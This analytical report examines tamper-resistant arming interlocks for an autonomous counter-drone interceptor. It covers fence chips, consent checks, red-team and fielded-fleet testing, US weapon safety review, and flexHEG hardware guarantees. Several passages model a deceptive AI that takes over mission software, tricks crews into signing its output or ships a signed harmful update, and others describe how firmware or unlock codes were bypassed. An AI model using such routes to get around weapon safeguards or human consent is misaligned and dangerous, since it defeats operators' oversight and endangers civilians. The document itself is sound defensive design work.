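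5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be too great for the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

In one simulated test of the governor, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

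The design addresses some of the concerns about AI-written changes by requiring "special two-key permission" to change the stored laws of war, though the rules for a particular mission are easier to change. Each prohibition also has a field that marks it as active or inactive, partly so that operators can override it. Software that could write to that field could turn off a prohibition without editing its text.

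A larger weakness is that the prohibition on attacking landmarks applies only if the program has produced a statement that a landmark is nearby. If the cemetery is missing from the map, the governor has no basis for blocking the attack. The protected-site list has the same problem, and a hardware lock on the governor would not fix it. The researchers described accurate target identification as a major assumption, although they believed it was ultimately possible. Their scenarios show that the program can reason correctly from correct facts, which is weak evidence of how it would handle false ones.

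It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever planned to use the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that researchers finish such a project, hand it in and get little or no feedback. Chavannes and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a governor could help autonomous weapons comply with the law, but noted several unsolved technical problems. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the main problem to be turning legal constraints into signals a machine can check. For the interceptor, this is a reason to lock a few crude conditions and leave legal judgment to the operator.

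### Active shields

In 1987 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested building weapons that could be used only for defense, which he called active shields. A shield would sense its surroundings and fire only if certain conditions held, such as an enemy having already attacked. Patell and Guest revived the idea as a way for the United States to reassure rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They call it speculative and think the US is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

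They set three conditions. First, rivals would have to be confident that the weapons really were shields, that nobody could remove the constraints, and that the US was not building unconstrained replacements. Second, shields would have to make up a large enough share of the US arsenal. Third, it would have to be difficult for either side to deceive the shields about whether an attack had taken place.

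The last condition is the most relevant to the interceptor. An operator might fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Negotiators would also have a reason to propose conditions that their own side secretly knew how to fake. Patell and Guest argue that a fence would be easier to agree on and harder to deceive, because the weapon has to determine only its own location. A rule against striking first requires a much more complex judgment about what someone else has done. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

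The calculations for the interceptor support this distinction, with a qualification. The chip can calculate its position with a known error for the first few minutes of flight, using sensors that the mission computer cannot reach. No sensor can directly detect whether an attack has occurred, and no calculation gives a maximum error for that judgment. But Patell and Guest consider a government that might deceive its own weapons. This is a harder problem than a careless or deceptive AI, because a government that built the interceptor's fence chip could build another drone without one.

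### How DJI withdrew its flight fences

A geofence enforced by software lasts only as long as the company behind it wants to keep it. DJI, a Chinese consumer drone maker, introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013. Fortune (2015) reported that the system compared the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and refused to enter restricted airspace. By then DJI was loosening the system so that users with verified accounts could unlock some of the zones themselves. It planned to deliver the change through updates to its app and firmware. In DJI's announcement of the new system, a company official, Schulman, called strict geofencing "the wrong approach" in most instances.

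On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its US no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". According to DJI (2025), operators see an alert near restricted airspace and remain responsible for deciding whether to fly. To get the change, they connected the app to the internet and tapped "Update", which replaced DJI's map data with data from the US Federal Aviation Administration. DJI had begun the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier.

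DJI gave reasonable arguments for the decision. Regulators had never required fences, and they held the operator responsible. DJI's zones did not always match the FAA's. Pilots with FAA approval, including public safety agencies on lifesaving work, still had to wait for DJI staff to unlock a zone. The company said there was no evidence of increased risk after the European change, but it had an interest in saying so.

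Others questioned the timing. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, noted that the announcement came ten days after a Commerce Department notice that could lead to a ban on DJI drones. DJI denied any political motive. Five days before the change took effect, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft in California, but AOPA said geofencing may have been irrelevant because the aircraft's path seems to have been outside the restricted area.

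DJI removed its fences through an authorized update, with no hacker, software bug or misbehaving AI involved. The June 2026 presidential memorandum would bar a weapon's manufacturer from making such a change on its own, but the government could still decide to withdraw a software fence.

The DJI case also shows the risk of locking too much. If DJI had burned its 2013 map into permanent memory, rescuers would have had to fly around outdated no-fly zones until somebody replaced the hardware. The company could have locked a much smaller rule, such as a maximum altitude, with far less trouble.

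### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Military rules change too. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg reviewed the document in June and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice, and it describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

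The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts may be accurate, since the chapter concerns the future. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the public has only the 2018 version, which the Pentagon had already updated once, in September 2024.

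The change would matter most for rule 2, because a locked consent check builds the current practice into every interceptor. If the Pentagon decided that a person only needed to watch, each interceptor would still require consent until technicians replaced its board.

That would cause difficulties in a large attack. If twenty attack drones arrived together and an operator had to hold down the consent button for the last 15 seconds of each interception, one operator would need five minutes to deal with all of them, and some would reach the airbase before then. Five operators would need one minute. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the opposite worry, which critics raised at a hearing in Washington in September. The lack of time for human checks is an argument both for dropping them and for slowing the weapon down.

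For the interceptor, the delay in changing the rule is mostly an advantage. Senior officials should decide openly whether to remove human consent from a weapon, and having to replace thousands of boards makes it hard to do so quietly. Political pressure to do it quickly may be strong. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the June memorandum directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" when updating its autonomy directive, and an official in a hurry might treat a locked consent check as one of those barriers.

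### Fixed limits and the duty to adapt

The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians and to call off an attack if they learn that the target is protected. What these duties require depends on circumstances that were unknown when the weapon was built. A limit that only blocks attacks might seem unable to conflict with these duties, because a commander can always hold fire.

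However, a badly chosen limit can endanger the people it was meant to protect. Suppose an attack drone approaching the airbase will pass first over empty fields, 1.5 kilometers away, and then over a village, 800 meters away. If a permanent fence prevents firing beyond one kilometer, the operator cannot destroy the drone over the fields and must either drop its wreckage on the village or let it reach the airbase.

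Permanent memory should therefore hold only limits that no lawful mission is likely to exceed, such as three kilometers from the launch box. A limit this wide protects fewer people, since the area within three kilometers of an airbase may well include a town. Most of the protection has to come from the smaller fence that the crew sets for each deployment.

The fence chip can make that smaller fence easier to shrink than to expand. It stores the current four edges and compares them with the new ones. If every edge stays in place or moves inward, one signature from the crew's console is enough. If any edge moves outward, the chip also requires a signature from a headquarters that does not share the crew's computers. An AI that had taken over the crew's planning software and tricked the crew into signing its output could shrink the fence or leave the interceptor unable to arm, but it could not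 extend the fence without also deceiving the headquarters staff.

The protected-site list needs a different approach because it gets out of date even if nobody tampers with it. The revised doctrine, which adds material on reducing civilian harm, appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts hope more automation could help prevent such errors, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. An AI system could usefully do this job if it were limited to proposing additions to the list. The console would refuse to launch an interceptor whose list was more than, say, a week old, and staff would have to check the proposals before signing the next list.

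## Testing the interlock and keeping it in place

The interceptor's interlock now consists of a fuze with physical locks, a safety processor with a frozen program, and a fence chip with its own switch. Somebody outside the manufacturer has to judge whether these parts work, and needs a claim precise enough that a test could prove it false. One such claim is that no software on the mission computer, whoever wrote or signed it, can arm the warhead before the fuze has sensed launch and a climb of 150 meters, without an operator's still-valid consent, or outside the fence that the crew signed. The claim leaves out rule 4 because that rule depends on the recognition model.

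### Tracing every stored bit

The judge starts from the circuit drawings, lists everything the interlock stores, and traces each wire that could change that data. Starting from the memory is more reliable than starting from imagined attackers, because it also finds connections nobody thought an attacker could use, such as a test pad left over from the factory.

| Stored item | Who can change it by design | Result that would sink the claim |
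|---|---|---|
| Consent program, ten-second limit and public numbers of the master key | Nobody | Any connection from another chip to the programming pins |
| Message counter, clock and flight number | The safety processor, and the console over the launch-box cable | The drone restarts in flight and then accepts an old message |
| Fence | The crew, with a headquarters signature to expand it | The fence chip accepts an unsigned file, or one that reaches more than three kilometers from the launch box |
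| Satellite receiver's firmware | Depot technicians | The mission computer can load new firmware into the receiver |

A restart of the safety processor is easy to overlook. Suppose the operator's message is valid until 410 seconds, and a loose connector cuts the processor's power at 404 seconds. If the chip restarts with its clock at zero and an empty counter, the mission computer can present the same message again, and it will look valid for almost seven more minutes. The safety processor should refuse all consent after a restart until someone reconnects it to the launch box.

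Drawings can be wrong, so the judge should repeat the exercise on a finished board with a meter. A single unexplained connection stops the test until the manufacturer explains or removes it.

### Giving a red team the mission computer

The HACMS red team began with full control of one partition. A bad update could replace all of the mission computer's software, so the interceptor's red team should start with control of all of it. The team gets the source code, the drawings and several drones with a lamp in place of the warhead. It can run any software on the mission computer but cannot open the case, because physical attacks need a separate test. If the lamp comes on without valid consent, the interlock has failed.

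The mission computer can still withhold consent or show the operator old video. The judge should record these results, but they do not contradict the claim.

Part of the testing is automatic. A program that sends the safety processor 1,000 random messages a second for six weeks will send about 3.6 billion. If none closes the switch, testers can be 95 percent confident that a random message would close it less than about once in 1.2 billion tries. This is good evidence that electrical noise is unlikely to close the switch, but it is almost no evidence about an attacker, who will not choose messages at random.

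When a skilled team finds nothing, the judge can roughly estimate what that result means by planting flaws. If the judge hides ten flaws in a copy of the safety program and the team finds eight, the team would probably miss about one in five real flaws of similar difficulty. The rough estimate for a 500-line program was 1.15 security bugs on average and a 32 percent chance of none. If this team examines the real program and finds nothing, the average falls to 0.23 and the chance of none rises to about 79 percent. A judge who wanted 99 percent would need more teams or a shorter program. The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because nobody knows what the real ones look like.

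### Installing a signed, harmful update

The next test assumes that every human check has failed. The judge's staff write an update that continuously requests arming, discards cancellations, shows the operator old video and tries to write to every chip it can reach. They sign it properly and install it through the normal route.

The mission computer should accept this update, since the signature is valid. The arming switch should stay open unless the operator consents and the drone is inside the fence. The claim is false if the update changes anything stored in the safety processor or the fence chip, apart from the counter and clock that change in normal use. It also fails if the manufacturer can pass only by arguing that its reviewers would have caught the update, because the lock is meant to work even when reviewers miss one.

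The test creates an update that would be dangerous if it leaked, so the judge should use drones that hold the public half of a separate test key. No interceptor in the field would then accept the update.

The same staff could also slip a harmless but detectable change into an ordinary release and count how many reviewers notice. This would test the interceptor program's reviewers without waiting for a real mistake. The result should not affect the verdict on the interlock.

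### Checking the proofs against their assumptions

A proof about the safety program holds only while its assumptions are true, so the judge should check each assumption by taking measurements on the finished drone.

The consent rule assumes that the console's and drone's clocks each gain or lose no more than 50 parts per million. If a winter night in the launch box raised that to 500, the clocks could differ by 1.2 seconds after twenty minutes. The manufacturer could fix this by shortening the consent period or buying a better clock. It would be much worse if the mission computer could make an assumption fail, for example by using a shared power regulator to lower the safety processor's voltage. A proof that relies on steady power would then depend on the software that the safety processor is there to restrain, and its claim would fail.

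The written specification is also an assumption, and the HACMS geofence failed because of an assumption. A simple check is to give operators twenty written situations and ask them to predict what the drone will do. For example, the operator releases the consent button at 403 seconds and the interceptor reaches its target at 404. Most people would probably expect the warhead to be inert. If the console sends a two-second message every half second, the warhead could still be armed until almost 405. Designers and operators should discover this mismatch in the written test, so that either the designers can shorten the messages or the operators can learn to expect the delay.

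### Comparing fielded drones with the approved design

The tests so far cover the drone that the manufacturer delivered. Drones in the depots may differ from it because technicians have replaced boards, a supplier has substituted a part, or a unit has made its own changes.

Attestation can identify a drone with the wrong firmware, but it cannot reveal an extra wire. Inspectors therefore have to pick drones at random and open them. If a fraction f of the fleet has been altered, the chance that a sample of n drones includes at least one of them is

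1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5 percent of the fleet has been altered, a sample of 59 drones has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered drone. If 1 percent has been altered, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Sampling is a good way to find a bad batch or a common field modification, but it is unlikely to find one altered drone among 50,000.

For each drone in the sample, inspectors compare the wiring with the approved board and send the safety processor expired, repeated and misaddressed messages. A few boards should go to a laboratory that can examine the memory directly, which destroys the chip. If one board arms on an expired message, inspectors can't vouch for the fleet's interlocks until they know how many other boards share the fault.

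### AI tools that search for firmware bugs

AI tools make much of this testing cheaper. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and repair bugs that ended in August 2025, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Most of that code was not firmware, but MacDonald and colleagues' tool has had similar success with security chips.

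A clean scan is still weak evidence. Of the 25 issues from their five scans of a Caliptra program, 16 turned up in only one scan. Ecologists have a formula for this situation, because they also have to estimate how many species they missed when many appeared in only one survey. With five scans, the number missed is at least roughly

(4/5) × a² ÷ 2b,

where a is the number of issues found in exactly one scan and b is the number found in exactly two. Here a is 16, and b can be at most 9, since only nine issues turned up more than once. The five scans therefore probably missed at least eleven more issues, unless many of the 25 were false alarms. The judge should keep scanning until new scans stop finding anything new, and should use tools built on different models.

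An attacker can run the same bug-finding tools. The interceptor's program is not secret, and a captured drone might reveal it anyway, so the judge should assume that attackers have a copy. The manufacturer can run the tools first and fix whatever it finds before burning the memory. After that, nobody can patch the program, so one frozen in 2027 and in service until 2047 has to withstand the tools of 2047.

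This is the best argument against permanent code, and the interceptor's design only partly addresses it. The safety processor accepts three short messages, and engineers can test its comparisons exhaustively, so later tools have few places left to find flaws. They could still find flaws in the signature check and the code that reads incoming messages. The military should run the newest tools on the frozen program every year and decide in advance what kind of finding would ground the fleet.

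### How US weapon safety boards review a design

In the United States, a weapon safety board would normally judge the package of safety evidence that the weapon program prepares. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) names a board for each of three services: the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board, the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board.

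Under the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), the services' weapon, fuze, ignition and software reviewers together produce one set of findings for weapons that two or more parts of the department will use. According to AcqNotes' *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Process*, this joint review happens alongside the services' own reviews, and again when a change could affect a joint weapon's safety. Buying an interceptor off the shelf would not avoid review, at least in the Air Force, because the Department of the Air Force requires certified safety analyses for new munitions from any source before they enter its inventory.

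A 2011 Navy briefing at a fuze conference held by the NDIA, a defense industry association, described a specialist panel that examines the analysis and testing of "safety-critical software, firmware, and software-like devices". The interceptor's safety processor would fall within the panel's scope.

Reviewers also start early. According to *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), initial safety work on an autonomous weapon was supposed to finish before the weapon entered engineering development, and it covered storage, handling, transport and use for the weapon's whole life. Hall, an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, thought the review process would need only minor changes as autonomy grew, but he warned that a cyberattack might let an enemy take over an autonomous weapon.

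The boards' methods for preventing accidents also suit this problem. When the Army's fuze reviewers set the failure probability of software near 100 percent, they are already asking what happens if the mission computer does the worst possible thing. But a fault tree shows only the connections its analysts know about, and a red team with the actual drone might find one they missed. A program that claims resistance to AI-originated changes should therefore bring the board both a fault tree and red-team results.

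### The September 2026 counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. According to the department's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a weapon's safety review while the system, its configuration and its intended use stay the same, unless a material change adds a new risk.

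Other provisions also push for speed. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). They must also use approvals and test results that other services or federal agencies have already produced, according to ExecutiveGov. If an approving official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office (*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace*, 2026). Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November, but the changes Vincent described concern who coordinates the legal reviews (2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

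For a weapon whose software changes every three weeks, whether an update gets a new review depends almost entirely on the meaning of "configuration" and "material", which the announcement does not define. If a new software version is a new configuration, the ban on repeat reviews never applies to an updated interceptor, and the boards could face seventeen requests a year. If "configuration" mainly means the hardware, an update gets a new review only when somebody decides that it is material and creates a new risk. Given the pressure to avoid delay, this looser reading seems more likely to be used in practice.

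Under that reading, small changes could add up without anyone reviewing the total. Suppose each update adds 20 milliseconds to the delay in the operator's video. No single update looks material, but after a year, 17 updates have added 0.34 seconds. If the interceptor and its target approach each other at 100 meters per second, they close a further 34 meters before the picture reaches the operator. The remedy is to compare each update with the last version a board reviewed instead of with the version before it.

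A locked interlock makes the rule much safer to follow. The fuze, the safety processor and the fence chip stay the same through every mission computer update, so a board that approved them once can reasonably let the approval stand. The frozen program's fingerprint could define "same configuration". A manufacturer that keeps its interlock on the mission computer can't make this argument, but it may even benefit from the memorandum, because it could call each change to the interlock immaterial. The Pentagon could close this gap by declaring any change to the interlock material.

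Sharing reviews can also spread a mistake to every program. Vincent reported that Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which is in charge of counter-drone work, will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures. Every program can then use the lessons from one interceptor, but a reviewer who must use an earlier approval is less likely to find an error in it.

Timing is the other difficulty. The HACMS red team needed six weeks, but a requester can complain to the Secretary's office after 30 days. The announcement does not provide for automatic approval if an answer is late, and it states that the memorandum does not authorize compromises to public or service member safety. Still, the interceptor's manufacturer should finish the red-team test before it files the request, because a board that asks for one afterwards will have to explain the delay.

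### When the owner removes the interlock

All of these tests assume that the weapon's owner wants the interlock, but the owner may change its mind. A military can order the next batch without a safety processor, fit a different fuze, or run a wire around the arming switch. Anti-tamper techniques cannot stop a government with its own factories from doing any of this.

An owner can also leave the device in place but make it useless. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this. The interceptor's master key creates an equivalent weakness. If a headquarters used the key to authorize a console that sends consent automatically, every check in the safety processor would still pass.

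Field modification is common in the war in Ukraine. Both sides have flown DJI consumer drones, and Russian developers distributed modified firmware, known as 1001, that removed the drones' altitude limits and no-fly zones. Workshops on both sides have fitted warheads to racing drones, often with improvised firing circuits instead of standard fuzes. These changes were understandable, since limits meant for hobbyists got in soldiers' way and proper fuzes were scarce.

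In July 2025 the firmware's developers reported that hackers had broken into the servers they used to distribute it. A unit that replaces the manufacturer's software to escape one restriction also accepts everything else in the new firmware, usually without anyone having reviewed it.

DJI's limits were in software, so people could remove them with a computer and a cable. Removing the interceptor's fence chip would take a soldering iron and some knowledge of the arming circuit, and the work would have to be repeated on every drone. That is enough to prevent casual changes, but it won't stop a workshop with time and a strong reason. Jamming would provide that reason if it kept the fence chip from arming drones that the airbase urgently needed. To keep the interlock in place, the designer therefore has to make sure the chip rarely blocks arming by mistake, which matters at least as much as how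 well the case is sealed.

A defense ministry can still use the lock to make it hard for its own units to remove the interlock, much as permissive action links were meant to stop a rogue officer, but the lock can't stop the ministry itself from removing it.

### The flexHEG proposal for AI chips

The closest parallel to a tamper-resistant weapon interlock comes from proposals to govern AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called flexHEG for the chips that train and run large AI models. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small separate processor that can read the data going in and out of the chip. The guarantee processor could certify, for example, that a company trained a model with less than a set amount of computing, without revealing how. It could also block work that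 breaks an agreed rule. The researchers hope that rival states could use this to make promises about AI that the others can check.

The guarantee processor does nearly the same job as the interceptor's safety processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one version, called an interlock, in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor, so nobody needs to trust the AI chip itself. The arming switch has the same role in the interceptor.

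The proposals differ most on whether the rules can change. FlexHEG rules are meant to be updatable, because AI and the agreements about it will both change, and an update would need approval from enough of the parties named in advance. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor could block its chip unless it receives a firmware update every few months. This makes sense for a data center, but an interceptor that stopped working after three months without an update would fail in a long war, when its supply lines are most likely to be cut. The interceptor's consent rule is simple enough to freeze, so it does not need regular updates.

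### Evidence of tampering and prevention

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between checking what a chip has done and guaranteeing what it will do. Checking only requires that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. Seals and cameras may be enough, because a cheater who expects to get caught has a reason not to try. A guarantee requires an enclosure that detects tampering and permanently disables the chip before the attacker gets around the rule. Otherwise a state could openly break the seals and keep using the chips.

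The same distinction applies to the interceptor. If an ally wants to know that the drones it helped pay for still have their consent check, an annual inspection of seals would be enough, because the ally can stop paying if it finds a broken one. Seals would not stop a captured or stolen drone from attacking somebody tomorrow, or reassure a rival that fears the consent checks will all be removed on the first day of a war.

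An enclosure that prevents tampering by disabling the drone can also disable it by mistake. If that happened once in 1,000 drone-years, a fleet of 50,000 would have fifty drones disabled a year, or about 2 percent of the fleet over twenty years. Heat, vibration and rough handling would probably make the rate higher than in a data center. An enemy who learned to trigger the mechanism from a distance could disarm the airbase, so Petrie and colleagues want the tamper response to be self-contained, with no way to set it off remotely.

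Making the interlock harder to tamper with can also make it harder to repair. Petrie and Aarne note that parts added to a finished chip are easier for an attacker to disconnect than parts built into it. The interceptor's safety processor sits on a plug-in board so that technicians can replace it after a fault, but this also makes it easy to bypass. A government that mainly fears bad updates should keep the plug-in board. One that wants to convince other governments would have to seal the safety processor, the fence chip and the fuze's electronics into a single unit, and discard the unit whenever any part fails.

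The researchers suggest that flexHEG devices might someday verify what limits a military drone has on its behavior, but they call the idea speculative. They describe preventing anyone from swapping out the device during a conflict as "a very difficult problem."

### Who would have to trust whom

A military that uses the interlock only to guard against bad software has to trust the chip factory, the manufacturer and whoever holds the master key. It can check the first two by inspecting a sample of boards. A foreign buyer also has to trust that the seller has not hidden a way to disable the drones. A rival government trusts neither the seller nor the owner, and will accept only what it can examine itself.

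For AI chips, Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting each side's experts question it. Inspectors would then take randomly chosen parts apart to check whether they match the design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers and having them vote, so that a hidden flaw from one factory cannot decide the outcome. Voting would not help if all the processors ran the same faulty program, as the TRITON controllers did.

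Much of this would work for the interceptor, because its interlock contains almost nothing secret. The owner could publish the consent rule, the safety program and the board's circuit. An inspector could choose drones at random, and the owner could cover the camera, the mission computer and the warhead before opening them. The inspector could trace the wires between the safety processor and the fuze, take away some boards for destructive examination, and test others with expired and repeated messages. The owner would mostly reveal how the interlock connects to the fuze, which is sensitive but far less so than the recognition model or the radio. The owner would first need to erase each board's device secret, or the inspector could use it to forge attestation reports.

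The inspector could not check that a person presses the consent button, since a console with an AI behind it would produce the same signatures. The inspector also could not learn whom the recognition model would attack without seeing the model. Sampling covers only the drones the owner declares. If a government shows inspectors 10,000 interceptors with perfect interlocks and keeps 2,000 without them in another country, no sample from the first group will reveal the second. Petrie and colleagues accept the same limit for AI chips, because any state that can make chips could go back to making them without the device. Drones are much easier to make than chips, so an agreement about interceptors would have to rely more on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers than on anything inside the drone.
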